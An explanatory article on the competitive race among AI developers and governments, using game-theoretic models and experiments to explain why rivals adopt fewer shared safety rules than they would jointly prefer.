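# Competitive pressure between AI developers and governments as a barrier to shared rules

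## What the race is, and why it bears on shared rules

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and to gain from them commercially or strategically. Shared rules are limits or duties that bind several competing developers or states at once by law, treaty or agreement. The race bears on AI policy because most proposals for such rules meet the objection that whoever accepts a limit first will lose ground to a rival that does not. When the heads of several leading US companies called for slower development in September 2026, their proposals depended on collaboration among rivals and, to some extent, on government regulation (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) identifies the fear that a rival will press ahead as one obstacle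 to such a slowdown, but also finds conditions under which profit-maximising firms hold back voluntarily.

### Three competitions under one name

The most visible race is commercial. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, compete for customers, researchers, chips and investment. Economists call a competition a technological race when the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI may have no finish line, in which case companies run a perpetual race to stay ahead of one another. Recent model releases look more like a perpetual race. The Hindi daily Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026, and 44 since the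 start of the year.

States compete over AI for military and economic strength. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the extreme case, a race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. People who favour such a race assume that the first state to build ASI gains a decisive military advantage over every other. Katzke and Futerman distinguish this from the milder aim of keeping a general technological lead, which they took to be the dominant view in US politics when they wrote. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still expressed the milder aim two years later, when he called American companies' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

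The third competition is over the rules themselves. In regulatory competition, governments adjust their rules to attract or keep firms that could locate elsewhere. Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, names it separately to distinguish it from the race to develop the technology. Because AI companies can move fairly easily, Askell and colleagues expect that a strict national law could lead governments to compete for them without making development any more careful. This competition need not weaken the rules, since, as Smuha observes, regulation can also give firms legal certainty and help the technology spread. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, add that companies, like countries, use the choice between legal regimes to protect their interests.

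In practice these competitions overlap. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) reports on simulation games about AI development. In most of the games, states raced by proxy, by funding companies, buying from them or partnering with them. States competed directly in a large minority of games, which often required a government to nationalise its developers. Such games show what players find natural, which is weaker evidence than what governments do, but the proxy pattern fits Bessent's remark well.

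The word "race" also causes confusion. The Internet Governance Project objected in *The Narrative May 1 2021* (2021) that US talk of a race with China conflated commercial rivalry, world hegemony, military power and a contest of values. Qian describes a similar habit in Washington now in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. People there cite China's talent, data or electricity as reasons not to slow the most advanced US models, although Chinese models consistently trail on measures of general capability. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this is of little help to a developer who lacks the advanced chips to use it.

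The distinction affects who can make shared rules binding. A national law can bind companies that race inside one country, but no legislature has authority over competing states. Where governments compete to attract firms, the people who would write the rule are themselves competitors. Evidence about one contest therefore does not carry over to another. Proof that two companies cut their testing to ship sooner, for example, would be little help in predicting whether Beijing or Washington would break a treaty.

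### The main actors in late 2026

The main US developers are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The leading Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Xiaomi. Many Chinese models are open-weight: the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter the model. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks. The best public US model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The article also cited an estimate by the research group Epoch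 AI of a six-to-seven-month gap between two slightly older models, one from each country. The US and Chinese governments matter most because these companies are based in their countries and because US controls on advanced chips limit what Chinese developers can train. The European Union is home to none of these companies but has still gone ahead with regulating AI.

### Two games that look alike

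The underlying difficulty is what social scientists call a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes it does better by not cooperating. Askell and colleagues apply the idea to safety work. If one company cuts its testing to ship sooner, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, which gives the others a reason to cut their own testing. If they all do, they finish in roughly the same order as they would have anyway, but with riskier products. This is a race to the bottom, in which competitors each lower a standard because the others may lower theirs.

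Some collective-action problems are best left unsolved. A price war is one for sellers, but customers gain from it, and antitrust law exists partly to stop firms from agreeing to end it. AI rules raise a similar concern, and Fudenberg and Koh note critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms. But cutting safety differs from cutting prices because it may harm people who never bought the product.

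Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple versions of the problem. In both, developers A and B each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain themselves or to race. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are illustrative, and larger is better. The first version is the prisoner's dilemma.

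| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 points by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each by holding back. A promise from B to hold back would not change this, even if A fully believed it, because A would still get more by racing. If an authority took 3 points from anyone who raced, a lone racer would get 9 and two racers would get −2 each, so each would do better by holding back whatever the other did.

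The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but can each catch a hare alone. Only the lone racer's payoff changes, falling from 12 to 2, perhaps because the racer has to live with the dangers of the system it rushed to build.

| Stag hunt | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Restraint is now A's best reply to restraint (10 against 2), and racing is its best reply to racing (1 against 0). So there are two stable outcomes, and both players prefer mutual restraint. They can reach it without punishing each other, but each needs enough confidence that the other will restrain itself. Askell and colleagues give the general condition, which compares expected payoffs. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain itself. Restraint is worth 10p + 0(1 − p) to A, and racing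 is worth 2p + 1(1 − p). Restraint is the better choice when p exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 12p + 1(1 − p), which is more than 10p at every probability from 0 to 1.

The stag hunt payoffs come from Katzke and Futerman, who call the game a trust dilemma and use it to model a race between states to ASI. (Their printed table swaps the two mixed cells, an error corrected in the version above.) They argue that a race would risk war, loss of control of the system, and extreme concentration of power at home, so each state would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would. They also show why a state without that confidence races anyway. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance that its own ASI would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards both results as equally disastrous, it builds.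 If inspections brought the second figure below 10%, the same reasoning would favour restraint.

The 11% threshold is optimistic, though, because it assumes that a state that holds back alone (0) does hardly worse than one in a mutual race (1). A government that expected to be at its rival's mercy might score holding back alone at −20, and would then need to be more than 72% sure that the other side would hold back before doing so itself. The argument starts by assuming a decisive military advantage, which makes such a low score more plausible. Katzke and Futerman can answer that a mutual race is nearly as bad as defeat, but their argument then depends heavily on how governments judge the danger of the race itself.

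A prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement that changes the payoffs, while a stag hunt may need only assurance that the other side will cooperate. One source of assurance is verification, which means checking whether a party keeps an agreement without relying on its word. Verification does not change the payoffs, but it lets each side see a breach and respond. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. If they are right, a race between states that was a prisoner's dilemma would have no obvious remedy.

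The prisoner's dilemma is easily confused with the stag hunt. Martin (2026), in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a company would do better by racing even if it were sure the other would slow down. A company that would slow down once it had that assurance is in a stag hunt. Which game applies may also depend on the subject of the rule. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

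Both tables simplify a great deal. Real restraint comes in degrees, and rivals may disagree about what counts as a breach. Rivals also interact repeatedly, so they can build trust and retaliate. For this reason, Askell and colleagues think one-round games tend to give pessimistic results.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that competition stands in the way of shared rules comes down to this:

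1. Being ahead pays.
2. Caution costs speed.
3. No party can be sure that its rivals will slow down.
4. No authority binds them all.

Therefore the parties adopt fewer shared rules than they themselves would prefer.

Companies that move first can win a larger share of the market, keep customers who would find it hard to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers early. For states, the benefit of moving first is mainly military power. But latecomers can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite researchers who argue that these advantages often outweigh those of going first.

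Testing and safety research take money and staff that a developer could have used to build its product faster, and better sales or fewer lawsuits may never make up the difference. But US developers would not necessarily lose their lead by slowing down, because Chinese developers would then have less US work to follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow US work closely.

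The United States and China are each suspicious of what the other will do. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites Chinese experts who saw the American debate about a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. It also cites US House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium. But a rival might not be able to keep a project hidden, since Katzke and Futerman expect work on ASI to look different from most civilian AI development, which would let inspectors tell them apart.

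The fourth premise appears true, and President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But two governments together have authority over all ten developers named above, so two national laws and one agreement between the governments might largely substitute for a common authority. By Bessent's account, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, so it is weak evidence that the two governments could agree on anything more ambitious.

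How much each premise matters depends on the game. In a stag hunt, players hold back because they are unsure what the others will do, so reliable checking could let them cooperate even with no authority above them. In a prisoner's dilemma, checking achieves nothing unless someone can also punish those who defect.

The conclusion concerns only rules that the parties want. A government that would reject a limit even if every rival accepted it disagrees with the limit itself and does not face a collective-action problem. Trump's hostility to rules that would "control or stifle" the technology may well be a disagreement of this kind, at least in part. The absence of a treaty therefore does not by itself support the argument. Better evidence would be a company or state that refuses a rule when it alone would be bound but accepts the same rule once its rivals are bound too.

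## How competition lowers safety in formal models

In a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, the modeler chooses the payoffs. Formal models of an AI race are attempts to derive them from what developers want, how fast they can work and how dangerous haste is. In most of these models, rivals take fewer precautions than they would choose jointly. The models differ on when this happens, and nearly all assume that precautions slow development.

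### Leads and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

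Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to the team, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning safely. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the strongest leads the runner-up by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety level s, letting it win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. The runner-up can instead overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth just under s − Δ. It does better by overtaking when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/e, unless Δ/e is above 1, in which case it takes full precautions.

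With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60%. If the leader were then more cautious and chose a safety level of 0.5, disaster would become more likely. The runner-up would get 0.25 by conceding and almost 0.3 by overtaking, so it would overtake and win with a safety level just under 0.3.

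To study how the number of teams affects risk, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ (mu). When capabilities are public and μ is no larger than e, the average chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). With μ and e both at 1, that is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. The top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own, so the leader has less room for caution. The risk also rises with more teams when nobody knows any team's capability, from 50% with two teams to 80% with five.

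Adding teams can lower the risk instead of raising it when capability counts for much more than skimping on safety. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, and enmity is 0.5. If μ, the importance of capability relative to skimping on safety, is 1, going from two teams to five raises the average risk from 56% to 72%. If μ is 4, the same change lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks when μ is 4, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

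The model assumes that the teams run a single race, know exactly how dangerous each shortcut is, and agree on how bad a disaster would be, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is useful for comparisons. In it, a bigger lead and less enmity make the leader safer, while more competitors usually make it less safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* uses the same set-up for companies, which may well prefer a rival's success to a disaster that damages the whole economy.

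### A repeated race for a prize

Developers choose their precautions repeatedly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds, in each of which a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler version of the payoffs. Playing SAFE costs c, while playing UNSAFE costs nothing and raises a developer's speed from 1 to s. In every round, two developers divide a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, the row player earns the following:

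| One round | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| UNSAFE | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

A developer earns 1.4 more by playing UNSAFE, whatever its rival does. Two unsafe developers earn 2 each and two safe ones only 1 each, so these payoffs alone do not create a prisoner's dilemma. Two further features give a reckless developer more to lose. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has some probability, called the setback risk, of losing everything. Whoever finishes first also gets a large prize, so far more is at stake than one round's sales.

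In this example, the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 rounds at safe speed. Two developers that always play SAFE split the prize, so each earns 50 per round, plus 1 from the market. An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes in two-thirds of the time and takes the whole prize, so it would earn 150 per round, plus 2.4 from the market. If its setback risk is 60%, it has a 40% chance of keeping these earnings, so it averages 61.0 per round. The same calculation gives the other entries.

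| Average payoff per round | 20% setback risk | 60% setback risk | 90% setback risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Safe against unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe against safe | 121.9 | 61.0 | 15.2 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 61.6 | 30.8 | 7.7 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by playing unsafe, so both get a payoff of 30.8 instead of the 51 they would get if both played safe. At a 90% risk, the race becomes a stag hunt, because the best reply to a safe developer is to play safe too. At a 20% risk, there is no dilemma, because two unsafe developers get higher payoffs than two safe ones. A rule that forced both to be safe would lower each developer's payoff by 10.6 per round.

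Han and colleagues give general boundaries for a race in which the prize outweighs everything else. Developers are better off if they all act safely when the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 33% in this example. But developers who copy whichever strategy earns more tend to settle on safety only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between these boundaries, they drift into unsafe play that leaves them all worse off, and regulation helps only in this range. Under the payoffs in the table, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of about 67%. From there to 78% it is a stag hunt, and developers still drift into unsafe play.

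The claim that regulation can do more harm than good calls for caution, because the calculations include only the developers' gains and losses and treat an early finish as a benefit. Han and colleagues also tested setbacks that hurt every developer in the race, and the boundaries did not move. But if a setback at 20% risk also did enough harm to the public, a safety rule would be worthwhile even though every developer opposed it.

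When the race is long and the prize very distant, each round's sales matter more, and safe developers do better than unsafe ones in the simulations with a 60% setback risk. If the risk is low enough, developers in such a race can be more cautious than is good for them.

In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can sustain cooperation by copying each other's last move. However, Han and colleagues found in 2020 that adding a developer who starts safe and then copies its rival did not make the AI race any safer. This is probably because one slow round at the start can be enough to lose the prize, so retaliation comes too late. Drastic punishment worked better. If safe developers could halt an unsafe rival, even if they had to halt too, safe behavior prevailed under all the conditions where it was collectively better.

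### Why more firms spend more on speed

Both models let a developer be more or less careful but include little about its budget. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

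A lottery much cruder than their model illustrates the incentive to shift resources from safety to speed. Suppose firms spend a total of 60 units on speed, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of that total. A sole firm gains nothing by adding another unit because it is already certain to win. One of two equal firms would raise its chance from 50% to 50.8%, while one of ten would raise its chance from 10% to 11.5%. Moving a unit from safety to speed therefore increases a firm's chance of winning almost twice as much with ten firms as with two, mostly at its rivals' expense.

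Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster that strikes everyone equally similarly does not affect the decision about when to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. Fear of catastrophe therefore does not reliably restrain racing, though it can in some models.

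The effect of extra money or computing power also depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. In a market with few firms they can also make it safer, because firms spend part of the increase on safety, but in a crowded market they make it more dangerous. So a cap on computing power could make AGI less safe in an industry of two or three firms. Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that company leaders who ask for regulation may mean it, since a rule that binds every firm relieves each of pressure to match its rivals.

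The finding about fragmentation, however, covers only cases where a fixed pool of resources is split among more competitors. It doesn't establish that more competitors generally mean more danger, because a new entrant that brings its own chips and money also enlarges the pool.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the racing labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research would extend this period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

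The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adjusts the strength of competition until the three labs in the model choose the scenario's speed. The 69 months and the 4% are the model's results. If the danger at full speed were below about 12%, no strength of competition would make the labs choose the scenario's speed.

Gan's main contribution is to separate two reasons labs hurry. A lab wants the prize, and it bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. On average, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule when the danger at full speed is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%. Adding labs has a less simple effect than in the Chicago model. If each lab adds its own danger, labs may put a smaller share of their computing power into research as their number grows, but the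 total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

### People and language models in the race

The results above describe what calculating players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a version of the repeated game, using the one-round payoffs given earlier. A Safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

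Each Unsafe move raised a player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, and a setback wiped out everything they had earned.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. Players facing a 90% maximum risk were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a player's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

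One reason the size of the risk mattered so little may be that the game's rules made a single Unsafe move tempting in nearly every case, even when playing Unsafe in every round was very dangerous. If both players stay Safe for nine rounds, the average length of a race, each earns 59 points. A player who makes one Unsafe move finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, at one-ninth of the maximum risk. Even when that maximum is 90%, that player earns about 99 points on average if the rival does not respond.

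The rival's last move did predict Unsafe play. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind took more risks when both had just played Safe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han chose these analyses after their main predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm the findings.

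Every participant was in a race, and only the risk varied, so the experiment cannot show how much competition reduced their caution. A comparison group working alone under the same risks would have helped measure this.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the game with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Seven models played 60 two-player trajectories each. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Most models kept to a few patterns of play, while the human players showed all eleven that the researchers identified.

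These differences are weak evidence of how AI systems would behave if they ran a company. A sentence in the prompt about the executive's taste for risk moved the rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

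Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which bear on the theory that more competitors mean more danger. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of decisions respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, but larger groups also had different payoffs and longer prompts, so these results don't refute the theory.

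### Whether safety must cost speed

In each of these models, a developer gives something up by taking more care. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score. In the Chicago model, speed and safety draw on the same budget. The repeated game assumes that buyers give more money to faster developers.

Labs can sometimes do more safety research without losing much speed. In Gan's model, halving the computing power that goes into capability research delays arrival by only four months, from 18 to 22, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Labs also use nearly half of their computing power to serve customers, and could take extra safety research from that half, which would reduce sales but not slow them down. When Gan requires every lab to spend 25% on safety instead of 5%, the risk in a race falls from 75% to 54%, so most of the danger remains.

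In the repeated game, unsafe developers would win the entire prize against a safe rival even if they were only 1% faster. Unsafe play would then be tempting but jointly worse at any setback risk between about 1% and 67%. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the danger shrinks as shortcuts become less useful. With five teams, public capabilities and enmity of 1, the average risk falls from 83% to 39% when μ rises from 1 to 5. The models differ because the teams in the second have unequal capabilities, so a small shortcut seldom changes who wins, though it often would between evenly matched developers. How much safety slows developers therefore matters less than how close the race is and whether a narrow lead wins everything.

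Customers could change the payoffs by giving every safe developer a bonus in each round of the repeated game. If only the one-round payoffs counted, a bonus above 1.4, or about a third of the market's value of 4, would make SAFE the better choice whatever the rival did. With the prize of 10,000 and a 60% setback risk, the bonus would have to be about 10 per round to keep a developer safe against a safe rival, and about 30 against an unsafe one, which is more than seven times the value of the whole market. Customer bonuses could therefore support safety in a perpetual race for sales, but they could not offset a prize of that size unless it went only to developers the customers trusted.

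The closest thing to such a bonus in these papers is the reward in the 2020 model by Han and colleagues. A safe developer helps another safe developer go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, but slows itself down. In several scenarios, this reward made development safer and faster without the risk of over-regulation that came with punishment. But the reward comes from a competitor, and none of the models estimates what real customers would pay.

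Customers would also pay more readily for some kinds of safety than for others. A company that buys an AI system suffers directly if the system leaks its data or deletes its files, so it has reason to choose a careful supplier. It would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a disaster that affected everyone, and it may be unable to tell which supplier is less likely to cause one. Demand for reliable products can therefore push developers to prevent failures that directly hurt their customers, while barely reducing the incentive to skimp on preventing wider disasters.

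## When rivals would slow down together

Most of the race models above end with a winner, but the one in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* does not. Two firms earn profits until a disaster strikes, and each can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would keep AI development at a safe pace without a government forcing them to. This restraint is known as pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping all development.

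### Speed, safety and profit

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. Safety, which stands for progress in safety research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While both firms' capabilities are at or below the safety level, there is no danger. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any time. The hazard, or rate at which disasters strike, usually rises and never falls as that firm gets further above the safety level. During a pause, systems already above the safety level stay dangerous until safety catches up with them.

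| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| α (alpha) | How fast a firm's profits grow when it races | 2 |
| β (beta) | How fast those profits shrink when its rival races | 1 |
| r | Discount rate, or how fast profits lose value to the firm the longer it must wait for them | 3 |
| g | Speed of safety | 1/2 |
| Effective hazard | The constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the model's changing hazard | 0.9 |

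All of these except g are rates per unit of time, and the unit has no fixed length in years. If a firm discounts future profits at 20% a year, one unit in the example is 15 years, and the effective hazard is 6% a year.

At discount rate r, a stream of profits that starts at 1 and grows at rate x is worth 1/(r − x) today. A constant hazard h makes later profits less likely, which has the same effect as raising the discount rate by h, so the value becomes 1/(r + h − x). If both firms race from the safety level, each firm's profits grow at α − β = 1, and racing is worth 1/(3 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3448. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow only half as fast, but there is no hazard, and pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4.

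### Two cutoffs

When the firms pace together, each avoids the hazard but gives up some growth, equal to (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 in the example. A leader that slows down alone loses more because its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. Its loss is (1 − g)α, or 1 in the example. These two amounts are the model's cutoffs.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
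|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone. Below the lower cutoff, a firm does better by racing even if it is certain its rival would pace. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will, because only the leader's capability creates the danger. "Pacing only" refers to the two strategies in the table and does not mean that either firm could make a race safe by itself. If two tied firms are racing and one slows down, the danger grows just as fast because the other keeps racing.

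The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the middle regime is widest when each firm's progress harms its rival most. Fiercer competition of this kind lowers the hazard at which pacing together becomes worthwhile but does not change the upper cutoff.

Faster progress on safety favors pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The effective hazard also falls, to about 0.26, because racing firms get ahead of safety more slowly. But it is now above both cutoffs, so the firms move from the middle regime to pacing only.

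### What the leader expects

The example starts with the leader exactly at the safety level, with a capability of 0.20, and its rival at 0.10. If the leader slows to safety's speed while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Racing from the start would have given the leader 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profits. If the rival keeps racing after catching up and the leader joins it, the leader gets only 0.3396, so slowing down was a mistake. If the rival paces after catching up, the leader gets 0.3699.

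The hazard and the profits are the same in both cases. Only the leader's belief about its rival differs, and either belief can prove correct. As in the stag hunt, the leader does not need to be certain that its rival will slow down. With these figures, slowing down is the better choice if the leader puts the chance above about 17%.

Company leaders have described their position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. The remarks fit the middle regime but are weak evidence for it, because they did not commit either company to anything and an executive whose company preferred racing could say the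 same.

The pacing strategy also requires the leader to let its rival catch up. In the example, a leader ahead by more than about 0.29 would do better to keep racing than to slow down immediately, even if it knew that its rival would pace after drawing level. A bigger lead made the leader more cautious in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but here it is a reason not to slow down, because the leader would lose more by giving it up.

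A deal could compensate the side that is behind without closing the whole gap. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Stafford and Trager, models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but when technological leadership is very valuable, the size of the gap affects whether the pact can prevent a race.

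Whether rivals would pause also depends on how long safety would take to catch up. Suppose two tied firms are already above the safety level and face a constant hazard of 0.9. They would pause only if the wait were shorter than about 0.12 units of time. If it were longer, the lost growth and continuing danger would make racing worth more than pausing. They would accept a wait several times longer if the hazard started near zero and grew with their distance above safety, as it does in the paper's example. In either case, the wait becomes too long once capability is far enough ahead of safety.

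If the firms start level with each other and with safety, they can stay there by both pacing until either one breaches, with the threat that both will then race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove, for a wide range of profit functions, that this works for hazards up to the upper cutoff whenever each firm prefers pacing together to racing together. Retaliation came too late in the repeated game by Han and colleagues, but Fudenberg and Koh's model has no final prize, so a firm that falls slightly behind still has future profits to protect and can still hurt the cheater by racing.

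### How long cheating can stay hidden

A threat to retaliate works only if the firm making it finds out about the breach. In another version of the model, firms deploy new systems after a fixed lag, and until then the systems stay hidden and bring neither profit nor danger. A firm that starts racing in secret therefore builds up a lead before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead in the race that follows.

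If the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the other figures are those of the example, pacing is worth 0.4. Racing in secret is worth 0.3448 if the rival responds at once and 0.4167 if it never finds out. The two choices are equally good at a lag of about 0.61, so pacing survives only if cheating comes to light sooner than that. The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the hazard:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
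|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

When the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, even a short delay in detection makes cheating advantageous. Once the hazard reaches the upper cutoff, a firm would not want to race even if nobody would ever notice. Racing together is also an equilibrium no matter how long detection takes, so prompt detection makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

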